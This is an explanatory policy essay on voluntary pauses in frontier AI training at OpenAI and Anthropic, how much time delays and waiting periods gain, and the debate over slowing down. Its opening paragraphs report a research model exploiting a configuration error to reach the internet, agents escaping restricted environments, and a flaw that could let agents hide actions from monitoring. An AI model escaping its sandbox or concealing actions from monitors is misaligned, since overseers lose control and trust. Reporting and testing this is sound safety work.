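| Anthropic | November to January | At least 6 weeks | Pretraining of its next model |

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

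OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training about three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Outsiders can hardly judge a voluntary pause under these conditions, which is a good argument for placing evaluators inside the companies.

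The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November affects pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects are continuing and that Anthropic has also postponed the release of some advanced models.

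Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These figures show effort, but not how much safer the next model will be.

### How much time does a delay gain?

Delaying one part of the work may gain very little time if the rest continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects to gain more time from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new, more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying this for 14 days, and Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days at first.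 The table shows Lifland's median estimates of how much later two milestones would arrive if such a period applied throughout the coming acceleration.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown, and he calls the results for the longer period highly uncertain. But the difference between the two kinds of delay makes sense, because a company that waits to train a model can do other research in the meantime and then catch up, whereas a waiting period slows every round in which AI helps to improve AI.

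The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. Suppose officials will notice a problem in January 2028 and have until January 2029 to act on it. If a one-year pause in AI progress begins between those dates, they have two years to respond instead of one. If the pause happens before 2028, both dates fall a year later. Officials who wait until they notice the problem still have only one year, so the extra time helps only people who prepare before then.

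Unlike a one-off pause, slower growth multiplies the time left to decide. If the doubling time of a dangerous capability rises from four months to eight, decision time also doubles.

Even a well-timed extra year would be too short for a law that takes as long as the European Union's AI Act did. If legislators did not use the year, its value would depend entirely on what companies and researchers achieved in that time.

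### The case against slowing down

President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A few days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it does not require anyone to slow down.

Competition with China is the most common reason for refusing to slow down. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if only American companies slowed down for the "extra year or two" he wants, they could lose their entire lead. He therefore supports tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions could make it harder to reach the agreement with China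 that he also wants. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and protect an American monopoly.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that America is serious, and resume slowly if China refused the deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than either of them, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

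Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a year's delay postponed cures that would have saved 10 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than one in 800. For a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the reduction would have to be more than one in 80. People who agree about the value of the cures can still disagree about the delay, because they have different views of how large the danger is and how much an extra year would reduce it, which would be very little if nobody used the year.

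### Can urgency cause bad decisions?

People on both sides of this dispute say time is short. Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which is a reason to hurry. Amodei warns of serious danger within months, which is a reason to slow down but also to act quickly.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. The people in a hurry are right in that story, but someone who raises a false alarm also asks others to act before they have had time to check it.

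Officials who believe they have only months may accept powers they would normally question. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training and release of dangerous models, but only through a clear procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, because the science of AI risk is still too weak. A government could also abuse the power to favour certain companies, and so create the concentrated power that early limits should prevent.

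Urgency can also leave the public out of decisions. Amodei argues that laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. This would be faster, but companies would write their own rules and voters would have little say.

When the evidence is weak, measures that are easy to reverse are safer. If the alarm turns out to be false, a company can stop using outside evaluators, and an emergency power with an expiry date will end unless legislators renew it. A permanent ban or a new agency with broad powers is much harder to undo.
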